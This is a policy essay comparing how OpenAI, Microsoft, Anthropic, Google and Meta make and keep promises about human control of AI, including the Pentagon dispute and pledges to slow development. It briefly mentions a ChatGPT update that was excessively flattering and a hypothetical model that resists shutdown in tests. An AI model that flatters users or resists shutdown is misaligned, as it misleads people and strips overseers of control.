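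In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, described what Microsoft calls "humanist superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human performance, and the humanist version would have limited autonomy, tend to specialise in particular fields, and "support and grow human roles, not take them away". Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". A month later he promised to stop developing any system that might "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). But Microsoft adopted the humanist label as it entered the race to build superintelligence. Until then, its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing human-level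 general AI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train (Fortune, 2025).

In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for public comment. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the draft's rules. Models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide information from human auditors. When they work alone, they must have an agreed stopping point and may not continue past it without new permission. A model must fail at its task if completing it would seriously violate the code.

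These rules are unusually specific, but they cover only Microsoft's own MAI models, so they don't apply when a Microsoft product runs on another company's model. The code also ranks above the policies of the organisation that deploys the model, which rank above users' preferences. If a welfare office deployed an MAI model to assess claims, the office's policies would rank second and its caseworkers' preferences third. Applicants would have no place in the ranking, because they don't give the model instructions.

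Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution and uses it to train its Claude models. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy over their welfare. Anthropic accepts users relying on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does for users but may not make it work against them.

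The constitution also addresses the fear that institutions will stop needing people. Anthropic points out that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. It wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help with such attempts, even if Anthropic asks. This is a clever answer to the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but it replaces a check that people hold with one that depends on how a company trains its model. The constitution also doesn't cover some of Anthropic's specialised models.

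Microsoft and Anthropic disagree about the moral status of AI models, though neither position determines how much control users get. BNN Bloomberg reports that Microsoft declares its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, while Anthropic is "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status. In eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’*, Microsoft's Suleyman criticises Anthropic for including such speculation in a document that shapes how Claude describes itself.

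### Who can hold the companies to them

| Text | Whose conduct it covers | Who can change it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's UN principles | Nobody's in particular | Altman | Nobody |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's models, and OpenAI where it makes commitments of its own | OpenAI | OpenAI; outsiders can test released models |
| Microsoft's draft code | MAI models, from 2027 | Microsoft | Nobody yet, since Microsoft has not trained models on it |
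| Anthropic's constitution | Claude models for general use | Anthropic | Anthropic; outsiders can test released models |

None of these texts is a contract with users. According to Hennis, Microsoft calls its draft a "north star", not a guarantee of present performance, and plans a revised version towards the end of 2026. *Microsoft Responsible AI Principles*, an analysis of an older Microsoft document by the compliance website ConductAtlas, concludes that no consumer, regulator or business partner can directly enforce that document, though US law against deceptive business practices could still apply.

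That law is most useful against precise claims. If Microsoft said a model it sold never resists shutdown, but knew from its own tests that the model sometimes did, the Federal Trade Commission could try to prove the claim deceptive. It could do little about a claim as vague as "humanist". Companies that want to avoid liability therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague, and Microsoft deserves some credit for drafting rules specific enough that people could tell if it broke them.

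Some safety promises have legal force. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not cover whether an assistant lets its users make up their own minds.

### Does wider access give people more agency?

AI companies have a serious argument that their products increase human agency. Altman expects AI to let people do far more than steam engines or electricity did. He thinks either a few companies or people in general will hold power over superintelligence, and he wants as many people as possible to have general AI. Automation is part of the same argument, since someone who no longer has to do her own accounts can spend that time as she likes.

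Suleyman gives medicine as an example. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20% at best. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the gap would be smaller in a hospital. But even a much smaller advantage could give a patient who lives hours from a specialist a treatment option she would otherwise never have heard about.

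The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman leaves out a world of many competing providers. Without them, wide access could leave a single company in control of the service everyone uses. The article says his principles also serve to justify OpenAI's business decisions. Altman cites universal prosperity as the reason for buying huge amounts of computing power while OpenAI's revenue is relatively small.

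Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that open-source AI would spread control more widely. Although he has a commercial interest in open-source AI, his argument is sound within limits. A town that runs an open model on its own computers, for example, can keep using it after the developer stops supporting it.

Wide access to AI also helps people less as workers than as customers. A translator who uses AI before others do can take on more jobs or go home early, but once everyone has it, her clients can translate most documents themselves. Altman seems to see this problem. According to *Keynote-Sam Altman*, Digital Watch's summary of one of his speeches, he accepts that AI will disrupt many jobs and that people need agency and collective power as well as tools.

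### What the companies earn from

Suppose an insurer pays a claims clerk $50,000 a year. An AI assistant that saves a tenth of her time is worth at most about $5,000 a year to the insurer, while an AI system that does her whole job is worth up to $50,000. An assistant that doubled her output would be worth just as much, but only if the insurer had twice as many claims to handle. So sellers of AI earn most by taking over whole jobs wherever demand for the work isn't growing, though they have no particular wish to remove people.

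Since 2018, OpenAI's charter has defined its goal as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman promised AI designed "to serve humans, not replace them" at a launch of seven new models, according to TechRadar. But in February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most tasks in white-collar jobs within 12 to 18 months. He could argue that automating tasks frees people for better ones, but Microsoft has not said what it would do if its customers cut the jobs instead.

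Some customers of AI companies have linked layoffs to AI. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, listed recent examples, including about 4,000 people at the payments company Block (40% of its staff) and 1,600 at the software firm Atlassian. It also cited the objection that companies exaggerate AI's part in routine cuts to please investors. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how many jobs AI has replaced, though better evidence that investors welcome such claims.

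Companies' interest in keeping users engaged creates a different conflict. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and explained that it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. It later wrote that its aim was not to hold people's attention. In early 2026 it began showing advertisements to some users, which gives it a reason to want more of their attention, although it promised not to optimise for time spent. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has promised "personal superintelligence" that helps people pursue their own goals. Since December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see. Anthropic has promised to keep advertising out of Claude. Under a flat subscription, very heavy use costs the seller money, but a company that depends on subscriptions still needs people to feel they can't do without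 the product.

### Lobbying and automated research

While EU legislators were drafting the AI Act, OpenAI lobbied them not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, as *Time* reported in 2023. The classification mattered because the Act's human oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. Altman's public position on regulation has also changed. In May 2023 he suggested to the US Senate that a government agency license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous", and in September 2026 he asked the Security Council for national and international standards.

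AI companies and their leaders now spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. That donation fits Anthropic's stated views better, but voters still have to compete with the company for their representatives' attention. A company's influence over its own regulation is worrying even when one agrees with the company.

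OpenAI's research plans could make it harder to keep people at the centre of decisions. In "Research acceleration" (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This need not contradict Altman's principle, because people could still choose the research goals, approve each large training run and decide what to release. But if AI systems produce more research in a night than the staff can read in a month, approval may become as empty as the housing clerk's twelve-second review. No one could tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise unless it named the decisions it would reserve for people and allowed enough time for each.

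### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The clearest case of a company suffering for such a promise began in 2025, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided it wanted AI for any lawful use, with no restrictions from suppliers.

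In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to agree, threatening otherwise to cancel the contract, declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use emergency powers to make it comply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a picture of anyone's life. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

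The designation was far more dangerous to Anthropic than the lost contract. Congress created such powers to keep out suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. The designation stops military contractors from using Claude in their defence work and can scare off other customers. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

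Its rivals accepted more of what the Pentagon wanted. xAI agreed to any lawful use. OpenAI announced a deal the day after the refusal, within hours of Trump's order. The Center for AI Safety describes that contract as allowing autonomous "kill chains", the sequence from choosing a target to attacking it. OpenAI says it keeps the same two prohibitions. Its published clause bars the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate" human judgement and doesn't ban autonomous weapons, the clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules. OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards and its staff's involvement. A few days after announcing the deal, it added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans. In April *The Information* reported that Google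 had accepted any lawful use, with wording against both practices but no power to veto the government's decisions. Google had promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025.

Not every rival simply took the business. Microsoft filed a brief in court supporting Anthropic, and Altman publicly opposed the designation.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according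 to The Next Web's "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic knew about the threats when it refused, so the case is strong evidence that it will sometimes accept a large loss to keep a restriction on how people use its AI. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend, but Anthropic could not have counted on that to make up for losing billions of dollars.

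The case is weaker evidence of a commitment to human agency in general. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because they were not reliable enough, and he did not rule out that they might one day be needed for national defence. Anthropic also makes the model used in Project Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, which reportedly lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. If they handle as many targets as before, each target gets a hundredth of the human attention it once did. A person still takes part in the decision, as Anthropic requires, but may have very little control over the result.

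The refusal also did not keep AI out of those uses, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. But it made them a public issue, and OpenAI might not have added its surveillance clause otherwise.

The Pentagon can reasonably argue that voters' agency should count here, since they elected the government, not Amodei, to decide how the country defends itself. But a supplier that declines to sell something takes no decision away from voters, because their government can buy it elsewhere or Congress can change the law. The designation went much further than either of these by punishing the supplier. If the appeals ruling survives, companies that sell to the US military will have a good reason to give up the power to enforce promises like Anthropic's.

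### Slowing down if others do

In February 2026, the same week that it defied the Pentagon over how a customer could use Claude, Anthropic weakened a promise about its own conduct. Since 2023 it had pledged to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. A pause could have lost the company its place among the leading developers. It dropped the unconditional version of the pledge, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

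Much of what AI companies and their staff now say about pace is conditional in this way. In "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pielemeier counts 1,386 signatories and notes that they blame competition for pushing companies and countries to put new capabilities ahead of safety. Signing took some courage, but employees can't commit their employers to what the statement asks for.

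Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with the support of Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

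A promise to slow down if others do can be sincere. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months. If it alone added a wait of 60 to 90 days each time, and did no other useful work meanwhile, it would lose about a quarter to a third of its time. If all its rivals waited too, it would lose no ground to them. The two states that both relax their rules face the same problem, and Suleyman himself describes it when he warns that less safe models may develop faster.

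Such a promise requires nothing of a company until the condition is met, and the US government is in no hurry to meet it. *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026) reports that at the Security Council meeting where Altman and Amodei asked for safeguards, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global governance. A company that meant its offer could still do the easier parts now. Anthropic could let evaluators in without waiting for a law, and publish how long it waited before each new model began work on its successor.

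Altman claims OpenAI has gone further. He told the Council, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," and promised that it would do so again. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, but Altman now calls that worry misplaced. Outsiders can't check a claim like his without knowing what OpenAI had planned to do, when it had planned to do it, and why it waited.

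David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves, Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). The charge has some merit. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. Rules that copy the leading companies' existing tests would also be easiest for those companies to meet, and OpenAI published its own proposal for standards the day before Altman spoke at the UN.

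When Sacks made a similar charge in 2025, Amodei replied that the California law Anthropic supported exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Altman also told the Council that standards should not lock in the established companies. The November plan includes measures a company would be unlikely to request just to protect its market, especially a government power to stop its own training runs. A wait that began at a fixed level of capability would hurt the leaders most, because companies behind them could keep working until they reached that level. If each company instead had to wait after every big improvement on its own previous model, the rule would tend to preserve the current order, and Sacks would have a better case. The charge therefore can't be decided without the text of a bill. A legislator could answer much of it by exempting small developers and choosing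 evaluators whom the companies neither pay nor appoint.

### The companies against the three tests

| Company | Can someone enforce its promises? | Can people observe failure? | Did they hold when they became costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not users | Partly; outsiders can test its models but not its claims to have slowed down | Mixed; it withdrew a flattering model, but accepted looser military terms than Anthropic |
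| Microsoft | Not users | Potentially, since several draft rules are easy to test | Too early for the code; no clear case for "humanist" AI |
| Anthropic | Not users | Partly; outsiders can test Claude but not most of what happens inside the company | Yes for its limits on military use, no for its pledge to pause alone |
| Google | Nobody could enforce the weapons pledge | Yes, because it published the pledge and then removed it | No |
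| Meta | Not users | Hardly, since "personal superintelligence" has no agreed meaning | No clear case |

xAI made no comparable promise about military use, so it had none to break. It would be perverse to mark Anthropic or Google down for having promised more than xAI did, and a table of broken promises tends to do that.

Any company could improve its result on enforcement without waiting for new laws by writing its public promises into its contracts. Hennis advises buyers to treat Microsoft's code as evidence of what the company intends and to compare it with how the models behave. A welfare office could go further and require, as a condition of purchase, that the system stop at an agreed point, keep records that auditors can read, and pass a quarterly shutdown test, with a refund if it fails. It could also add a term that Microsoft's ranking leaves out, giving applicants the right to complain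 to the office about faults in the system and have the supplier correct them.
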